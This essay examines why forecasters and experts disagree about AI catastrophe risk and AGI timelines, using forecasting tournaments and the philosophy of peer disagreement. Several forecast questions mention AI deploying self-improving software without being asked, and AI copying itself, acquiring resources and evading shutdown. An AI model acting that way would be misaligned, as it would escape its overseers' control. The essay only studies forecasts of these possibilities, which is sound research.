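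Some participants thought the debate had been shallow, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote several of their complaints in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Damien Laird recalled that teams posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise. If these accounts are typical, the XPT was a poor test of what a full exchange of evidence would do.

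A survey after the tournament had more respondents, but it offered no rewards for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, compared with 20% from 23 AI experts and 25% from all experts. AGI here meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters had earlier given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, so they evidently expected him to accept something short of this definition. They also gave a 3.8% chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 could not be lower if every forecaster were consistent. Some of the measured gap between the groups may therefore come from people who had not worked out what they thought.

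### Eight weeks between opposed camps

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited two camps of 11 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned camp were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them.

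Rosenberg and colleagues looked for people who could defend opposite views well, so these camps don't represent superforecasters and AI researchers in general. Such people are probably harder to persuade than typical members of their groups.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, so the sceptics probably studied the other side's case more thoroughly.

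The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log odds, the more natural scale for Bayes' rule. If the two camps had treated each other as peers and split the difference, both would have ended at about 12.5%, or at 1.8% if they had averaged their log odds, but neither camp came close to either figure.

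Argument may not explain most of the small change that did occur. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them credited the response to AI from policymakers and the public, a response that had grown after GPT-4's release that March. Only one cited a better understanding of the historical evidence on how often other species died out after humans arose.

By the end, each camp could summarise the other's best arguments much as that camp did. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. But people can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. There is no evidence that they wouldn't have,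 either. Still, after 80 hours, the sceptics' disagreement was clearly not due to a lack of exposure to the other camp's arguments.

### What the camps thought about timelines

Those forecasts were about catastrophe, and a person can expect AGI soon without expecting it to be catastrophic. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the arrival of powerful AI and its effects. The table gives the median answers.

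| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year in which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The event in the top row is the closest to AGI, and the camps practically agreed on how likely it is by 2100. But 2100 is so far off that this agreement could hide a large difference in expected dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2070 could both give it a 90% chance by 2100.

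The other two rows depend on what happens after AI becomes capable. The sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag, and that companies might not deploy powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but remain little used, while the concerned camp gave 4%. Much of the 405-year gap in the bottom row therefore comes from disagreement about how widely AI will be used and how much power it will gain, so it would be misleading to treat the gap as a difference in AGI timelines.

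Forecasts for 2030 show a similar pattern. The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned camp on a question about AI coding (70% to 65%) and on one about solving new mathematical problems (20% to 10%). But they gave a 2% chance that an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software that is better at writing AI software, while the concerned camp gave 10%. The sceptics seem to have doubted that AI would act on its own more than they doubted its intellectual abilities.

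Each of these figures was measured only once, so they show where the camps stood on timelines but not whether debate moved them. Rosenberg and colleagues still consider timelines an important source of the disagreement, especially how long AI would take to go from doing most cognitive work to surpassing people at everything relevant. The concerned camp expected that step to be fast because AI would speed up its own development.

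### Questions that might change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might change forecasts of catastrophe. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

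Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the likely effect with one participant from each camp. The figures are their chances of catastrophe.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If METR does not | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic gave such a finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22.2%, so the expected gap is

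0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

only one point smaller than before. (On the logarithmic scale they prefer, the reduction is about 5%.)

This follows partly from the rules of probability rather than from stubbornness, since a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average. If we use the concerned participant's own 31.5% instead of the combined figure, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The one-point reduction appears only because the sceptic thinks the finding less likely, and so expects the concerned participant to move towards the sceptic's view.

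For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds: superforecasters for the sceptics, and a list of five AI alignment researchers for the concerned camp. The median sceptic would not react at all if the alignment researchers became much less worried, and the concerned camp would react a little if superforecasters became more worried. The camps evidently did not regard each other as peers on this subject, which helps explain why hearing each other's conclusions had so little effect.

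Faster US economic growth and successful apps written entirely by AI would not change the median forecast of catastrophe in either camp, but they might well change forecasts of AGI. Someone who saw AI-written apps fill the bestseller lists could bring their AGI date forward by ten years and still think extinction just as unlikely, so researchers would have to search again for decisive questions about timelines.

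People are also poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts that spring because policymakers were paying attention. They were also asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median answer was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

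### When the world supplies the evidence

LEAP asked twice how important AI would be by 2040, so the answers show what happened to forecasts as new public evidence arrived. The question used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 (a technology of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The table covers people who answered both times.

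| Group | Mean in 2025 | Mean in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In 2025, the superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest level was level 7 (38%). By 2026, it was level 8 (43%), which 53% of the experts also chose.

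The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. So the averages moved because slightly more people made large upward revisions than large downward ones. The scale measures impact, which depends on adoption as well as ability, so the change can't be converted into years on an AGI timeline.

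Many new models came out in the nine months between the surveys, and everyone could read about them. Yet the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 levels to 0.81. Public evidence seems to bring groups together only if they follow it and take it seriously. LEAP's superforecasters had good reason to do both, because they were forecasting AI month after month.

Sceptics in the 2023 project said they distrusted long theoretical arguments but expected to respond to demonstrations, and the superforecasters' move fits that description. But LEAP's forecasters never differed as sharply as the 2023 project's two camps, so its results don't show that events would have brought those camps closer together where debate failed to.

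### Why disagreement survives

Unequal attention to AI could explain much of the gap in the XPT, where AI was one subject among several and some teams lost interest. It explains far less of the gap in the 2023 project, at least on catastrophe. On timelines, the LEAP gap halved, which suggests that some superforecasters had not caught up with the evidence. If the groups had differed only in their starting assumptions, the same news should have moved both by roughly the same amount, but superforecasters moved about twice as far.

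Different reference classes better explain why the camps of 2023 disagreed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both camps had the evidence for both comparisons, but they disagreed about which one AI resembles.

A participant also noticed that sceptics listed the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. With four independent items on each list and a 50% chance for each item, the sceptics' method gives a 6% risk of extinction and the other gives 94%. Forecasts of AGI dates can diverge in the same way. A forecaster who thinks AGI by 2040 requires clearing five independent obstacles, each with an 80% chance of being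 cleared, arrives at 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Another who sees two independent routes to AGI, each with a 50% chance of working by 2040, arrives at 75%. The two could discuss every obstacle and route without finding a factual disagreement.

Private evidence would need to be only moderately strong to explain the XPT's gap on AGI. Superforecasters gave odds of about 0.26 to 1 that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the five AI experts gave 0.85 to 1. If both groups had started from the same assumptions, unshared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 would explain the whole difference. But experts on other subjects seem to have thought much the same as AI experts, which counts against this explanation because a biosecurity expert, for example, is unlikely to have seen an AI company's secret results. The median for all experts was 45.5% on the Bostrom question and 2046 for advanced AI, even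 though most of those who answered did not specialise in AI. These experts may have deferred to AI specialists on their teams, or they may have gone into existential risk partly because they already expected powerful AI.

AI company researchers are a harder case because neither project gave outsiders a company's unpublished results. In the 2023 project, one concerned participant argued that a clever combination of existing methods could lead to superintelligence, but was uncomfortable giving details in such a public setting. Debate can't resolve a disagreement that depends on details one side withholds. The closest thing to an exchange is METR's work inside Anthropic, where outsiders saw private evidence and found more acceleration than they had expected. But METR's staff are AI specialists, so superforecasters or economists might have reacted differently. To find out, a company could show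 its results to a few of them under a confidentiality agreement and record when they expect AGI before and after seeing the results.

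## On what grounds a group may rank itself above the others

Each of the four groups could treat its own strength as decisive, whether that is private evidence, technical knowledge, a record of accuracy or an understanding of how technologies spread. Each can then treat the others' dates as further proof that the others are less reliable. If an AI company researcher expects AGI in 2032 and a superforecaster expects it in 2055, the researcher may conclude that superforecasters don't understand AI, and the superforecaster may conclude that AI company researchers believe their own hype.

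Elga gives the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. At the start, neither has any reason to think they are the better judge. Suppose one is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 20 independent disagreements, this friend should expect to have been right in 14, and should be about 95% sure of having been right in more than half. The friend would then seem to have excellent evidence of being the better judge without knowing who won a single race, which Elga calls absurd. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive are in much the same position, because they don't know the result either.

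### The independence principle

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a rule called Independence. When you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion. So you can't dismiss people who disagree with you on the grounds that your belief is true and they must therefore be wrong. A layperson could use that argument to dismiss a whole field of experts.

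The rule also covers the steps that led to the conclusion. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each and the other $45. The first can't reject $45 on the grounds that the shares come to $42.87 before rounding, because $42.87 comes from the same disputed calculation. But if the other friend accepts $42.87 and still says $45, the first may use $42.87 as a reason to reject $45. Christensen therefore suggests setting aside only the reasoning that is in dispute. Justin defends a similarly narrow version in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

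An insider can't call superforecasters poor judges of AI if the only evidence is that they expect AGI late. Nor can the insider object that superforecasters fail to see how scaling will lead to AGI by 2032, since that is the insider's own reasoning for the date. But the insider may use anything that the superforecasters accept. If both sides agree that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and disagree only about whether a system that can do month-long tasks could do every office job, the insider may use the trend as evidence. The insider may also point out that superforecasters' 2022 forecasts for AI benchmarks were too low, because both sides accept the results.

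A sceptic who argues that insiders must be captured by hype, since they expect AGI early, breaks the rule in the same way. The sceptic can instead point out that insiders own shares in their companies, and that people who think AGI is near are more likely to work there. Both facts hold whatever date the insiders give, but the sceptic should weigh them before hearing it. A sceptic who would have praised the same researchers' candour if they had said 2060 is objecting to the forecast of 2032 itself.

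Requiring independent grounds does not stop a group from choosing a standard that favours it. Martin (2020) argues in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a "peer disagreement" mean?* that you can assess an opponent's ability to know something only if the two of you agree on what would justify a belief about it. So judging that someone is not your peer shows only that you are more likely to be right given those assumptions. An engineer who trusts benchmark trends and an economist who trusts the history of growth could each rank themselves first without mentioning AGI dates. Martin's point is sound, but the two could still check which standard has been associated with accurate forecasts on questions that now have answers.

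### Reading the evidence correctly

Kelly thinks this approach leaves out the evidence itself. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he imagines two people with the same evidence, one of whom gives a hypothesis an 80% chance and the other 20%. The evidence supports 20%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly must revise as much as the person who misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 30% but the two people arrive at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference would put them at 80%, which seems too easy a way to reach a reasonable belief. In Kelly's view, people should believe what their total evidence supports, counting both the original evidence and the fact that someone disagrees.

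Christensen agrees that the pair who settle on 80% are not being rational. But he says splitting the difference is the right response to only one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't correct mistakes about the rest of the evidence. The person who started at 80% in Kelly's first case had a reason to come down apart from the disagreement. The person who started at 20% does nothing wrong by moving to 50%, because it is rational to respect evidence even if it later turns out to be misleading.

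Christensen also argues that the same fact can matter more to one person than to another. A volunteer in a drug trial who has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that impairs algebra should distrust their own algebra, but someone else working on the same problem has no such reason. Disagreement likewise gives the people involved a special reason to doubt themselves. An onlooker who studies the evidence in Kelly's first case and also arrives at 20% has one person agreeing and one disagreeing, and so should end up below 50%.

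Suppose the public evidence supports an 80% chance of AGI by 2035. On Kelly's view, forecasters who say 80% are then entitled to more confidence than those who say 20%. Kelly may well be right, but neither group can use this to rank itself first, because both believe they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly writes that there is "no magic red light" to show people when they have responded correctly. As Simpson notes, this is why Kelly accepts that people should give a peer's opinion some weight even when they themselves are right.

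Christensen has another argument against simply adding the disagreement to one's original reasons, and it seems decisive. In the restaurant case, $43 follows from the bill with mathematical certainty. If the friend who calculated it still gave that reasoning full weight, disagreement from any number of expert calculators could not rationally lower the friend's confidence. Most of Christensen's critics agree that the friend should become less confident, so they too have to set aside some of the original reasoning.

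A forecaster with no doubts about their own reasoning can still learn from disagreement. Chen and Worsnip argue in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that a peer's opinion can be direct evidence about the question as well as a sign that you have made a mistake. An AI company researcher can treat a superforecaster's estimate of 2055 like a reading from a second thermometer, which is useful even if the first one works.

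### What people know about themselves

*A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* (Lackey 2008) argues that the force of a disagreement depends on how confident you justifiably were and on what you know about your own situation. *Disagreeing with Confidence* (Besong) explains that this could include knowing that you are not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication. You may not know the same about the other person. If you also had very good grounds for your belief, this difference can break the tie between you.

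Christensen accepts that you can sometimes have grounds to trust your own answer over someone else's, and thinks this is compatible with Independence. Suppose you work out the bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator and always get $43. Your friend claims to have been just as careful and to have got $45 every time. It is now very unlikely that either of you made an ordinary slip, so the best explanation is something strange, such as a joke, a lie or a psychotic episode. You can rule out most of these for yourself but not for your friend. You could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so your reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

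A calculation with invented numbers shows that the tie-breaker works only if ordinary mistakes are rare. Suppose the chance that something strange has happened is 0.1% for your friend and 0.01% for you, because you know yourself better. The table adds the same chance of an ordinary mistake for both of you and applies the formula for Elga's test.

| Task | Chance of an ordinary mistake | Chance that you are right, if you disagree |
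|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 5% | 50.5% |
| Repeated checks with a calculator | 0.001% | 90% |
| Forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2035 | 40% | 50.1% |

In a dispute about AGI, knowing that you are sober and sincere gives you almost no reason to rank your own view above others, because sober and sincere people so often get such forecasts wrong.

More usefully, insiders know which unpublished results they have seen. Simpson accepts that people may keep their view if they know they have crucial evidence the others lack, but says the evidence justifies this, rather than any introspective sense of being right. This supports insiders only if their unpublished results are crucial.

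Besong argues that confidence and self-knowledge can't be enough on their own. Keith sees a man steal a library book and is sure it is his student Tom, who runs away when Keith calls his name. A colleague then says that Tom had planned to be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. On the strongest reading of Lackey's view, Keith could remain just as sure, because he had good grounds and knows more about his own state of mind than about his colleague's. That would be dogmatic, since he should seriously consider that he may have seen the twin.

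An engineer who has watched successive models improve with more computing power may be as sure of AGI in 2032 as Keith was of Tom. But if an economist points out that companies can't keep doubling their spending for long, the engineer's confidence doesn't answer the objection. The engineer needs to argue either that spending can keep growing that fast or that progress can continue without it.

### Conclusions that seem to reveal a mistake

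An answer can look so wrong that it seems to discredit whoever gave it. In an example that Elga takes from Christensen, you calculate that each person's share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend says $280. Elga thinks you may favour your own answer, because before doing the sum you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, your friend had probably made the mistake. But if your friend finds $28 just as insane, and you have each been right about half the time in such disagreements, neither of you has grounds to favour your own answer.

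Justin gives a more extreme case, adapted from Kelly, in which a well-informed editor suddenly denies that the Black Death happened. The natural reply, that it did happen and so the editor is wrong, violates Independence. Following Christensen, one can reject the denial without violating Independence, because an educated person who says such a thing is more likely to be joking or to have lost a bet than to have made an honest mistake about the evidence.

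Dates for AGI are rarely this surprising. Some engineers may find 2060 absurd, but some economists find 2029 equally absurd, so they are like the two diners who each think the other is insane. Well-informed people also give dates that are decades apart, so neither date is a sign that the person giving it is joking or having a breakdown.

The reasons people give for a date are better evidence of a mistake than the date itself. Someone who defended 2060 in December 2026 by saying that AI can't solve famous open problems in mathematics would be wrong about a public fact, and an insider could rate that forecaster lower without assuming anything about when AGI will arrive. The same goes for someone who defended 2029 by saying that AI agents already do AI research without help, since OpenAI's own figures show them failing at many research tasks.

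### When one dispute brings others with it

Independence is hardest to apply when people disagree about many connected things. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself on that question.

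One could object that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of disputes. Elga replies that this would remove so much of her outlook that there would be no fact of the matter about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. Ann may admire Beth's mathematical ability, but whether that makes someone a good judge of ethics is partly an ethical question. Ann therefore has no basis for calling Beth a peer and doesn't have to suspend judgement.

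Christensen doubts that Ann would have nothing to judge Beth by, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks it more plausible that the reason to give way weakens gradually as people disagree about more issues.

On Elga's view, people will mostly count those who already agree with them as peers. The two camps in the 2023 project on AI risk behaved this way, as each expected to learn most from people it already trusted. Elga says everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, because his view concerns only how much weight to give the mere fact that others disagree. But people who share an outlook probably also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

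AGI timelines come with linked disputes too. This table is a rough sketch of how they might line up.

| Subject | Someone who expects AGI by 2032 | Someone who expects AGI after 2050 | What both can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power will keep improving models | Money or data will run short first | How much models have improved so far |
| Benchmarks | High scores show that AI can do most real work | Tests leave out the hardest parts of a job | The scores |
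| Bottlenecks | AI research will remove them | A few stubborn tasks will hold back the rest | Which tasks AI fails at today |

An insider who sets aside only the AGI date will think a sceptic is wrong about all three subjects. Christensen uses an example about almanacs to explain when it would be legitimate to count these as three separate signs of bad judgement. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are right 1% of the time. You are sure yours is one of the good ones, and you compare it with a stranger's. The table gives the results for yes-or-no claims, calculated from these figures.

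| Independent claims on which they disagree | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Chance that yours is right about the first claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | Over 99% |

So repeated disagreement can justify distrust without breaking Independence, because you don't have to look up any facts. But the disputed claims must be independent of one another, and in the case of AGI they are not. Someone who thinks long-run history is a better guide than the past five years may disagree with an insider about scaling, benchmarks and bottlenecks for that reason alone, so their disagreement is closer to the first row of the table than to the third. The insider would also need to be sure in advance that insiders are not the ones relying on a bad source.

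AGI forecasters also have far more common ground than Ann and Beth. Even if they set aside their disputes about scaling, benchmarks and bottlenecks, they can agree on what models scored last year, whose forecasts were closest and how to score next year's forecasts. The two camps in the 2023 project almost agreed on how capable AI would probably be by 2100. This resembles Elga's milder case, in which Ann and Beth share much of their political outlook and disagree only about abortion and a few related issues. He says Ann may then have to give Beth's view significant weight.

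Forecasters can still disagree about how well a good record on near-term questions predicts accuracy on AGI, which is a smaller version of Ann's problem. Suppose forecaster A has been right on 80% of resolved questions and B on 70%. If that difference carries over fully to AGI, A is right in 63% of their disagreements. If it doesn't carry over at all, and nothing else separates them, the figure is 50%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it carries over should put A's chance of being right at 61%, and someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance should put it at 51%. Their estimates differ by about ten points, and neither person has grounds for ignoring A or B.

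### When nobody knows who is better placed

Two forecasters will often still be unable to tell which of them is the better judge of AGI. They could then suspend judgement, presume they are equals or presume nothing.

The best argument for suspending judgement, which Simpson makes about people who can find no advantage on either side, is that they would otherwise be right only by luck. But it goes too far to make it a general rule that you must give way unless you have independent grounds to think yourself the better judge. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that Elvis has told him nearly everyone is deluded. Because the man disputes almost all your beliefs, you have almost nothing undisputed to show that you are saner than he is, and the rule would make you give up most of what you believe.

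Suspending judgement is also hard to apply to dates. If it means giving a 50% chance to any disputed claim, a forecaster would have to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, which leaves no chance for the ten years in between. A forecaster could instead spread the probability over a wide range of dates that covers both views, but that is close to averaging the two forecasts.

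Presuming that the groups are peers leads to an equally weighted average of their forecasts. The best argument for this presumption is that any unequal weighting would be arbitrary, but the average also depends on how the forecasters are grouped. Suppose AI company researchers give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance, academics and superforecasters 30% each, and economists 20%. The average of the four groups is 35%. If AI company researchers and academics count as a single group with an average of 45%, the average of the three groups is about 32%. The difference is small here, but presuming parity doesn't determine which grouping is right.

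*Peer Disagreement and the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2017) argues that even equal weight is often too generous to yourself, because people overrate themselves. When you disagree with someone you regard as your peer, you should surprisingly often think the other person is slightly more likely to be right. If two forecasters at 60% and 30% both did this, they would pass each other, and the first might end at 40% and the second at 50%. That result is odd, but the warning seems sound, since someone who judges a rival to be exactly their equal has probably overrated themselves slightly.

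Christensen prefers a version of presuming nothing, in which you move towards another person's view to the extent that you have good independent reasons to think they are as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. You have strong reasons of this kind for a friend whose record at arithmetic is as good as yours, and almost none for the man in the foil hat. The best argument for this policy is that you can take disagreement seriously without letting any stranger with odd beliefs overturn yours.

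However, this policy seems to reward ignorance. An engineer who has never looked at superforecasters' records has little reason to regard them as equals, and so little reason to revise. The policy is reasonable only for people who have tried to learn about those they disagree with. This is fairly easy on AGI, because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes who is on its panel, how long they spent on the surveys and how some of their forecasts turned out. A forecaster who looks at this will probably find good reasons to treat many members of the other groups as roughly equal, and will then revise about as much as someone who had assumed they were equals from the start.

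Whether an outsider presumes parity matters more when insiders have evidence that the outsider cannot examine. An outsider who presumes parity gives these insiders equal weight immediately, while one who presumes nothing gives them less weight until there is some independent sign that the evidence is good, such as a report from an evaluator who has seen it.
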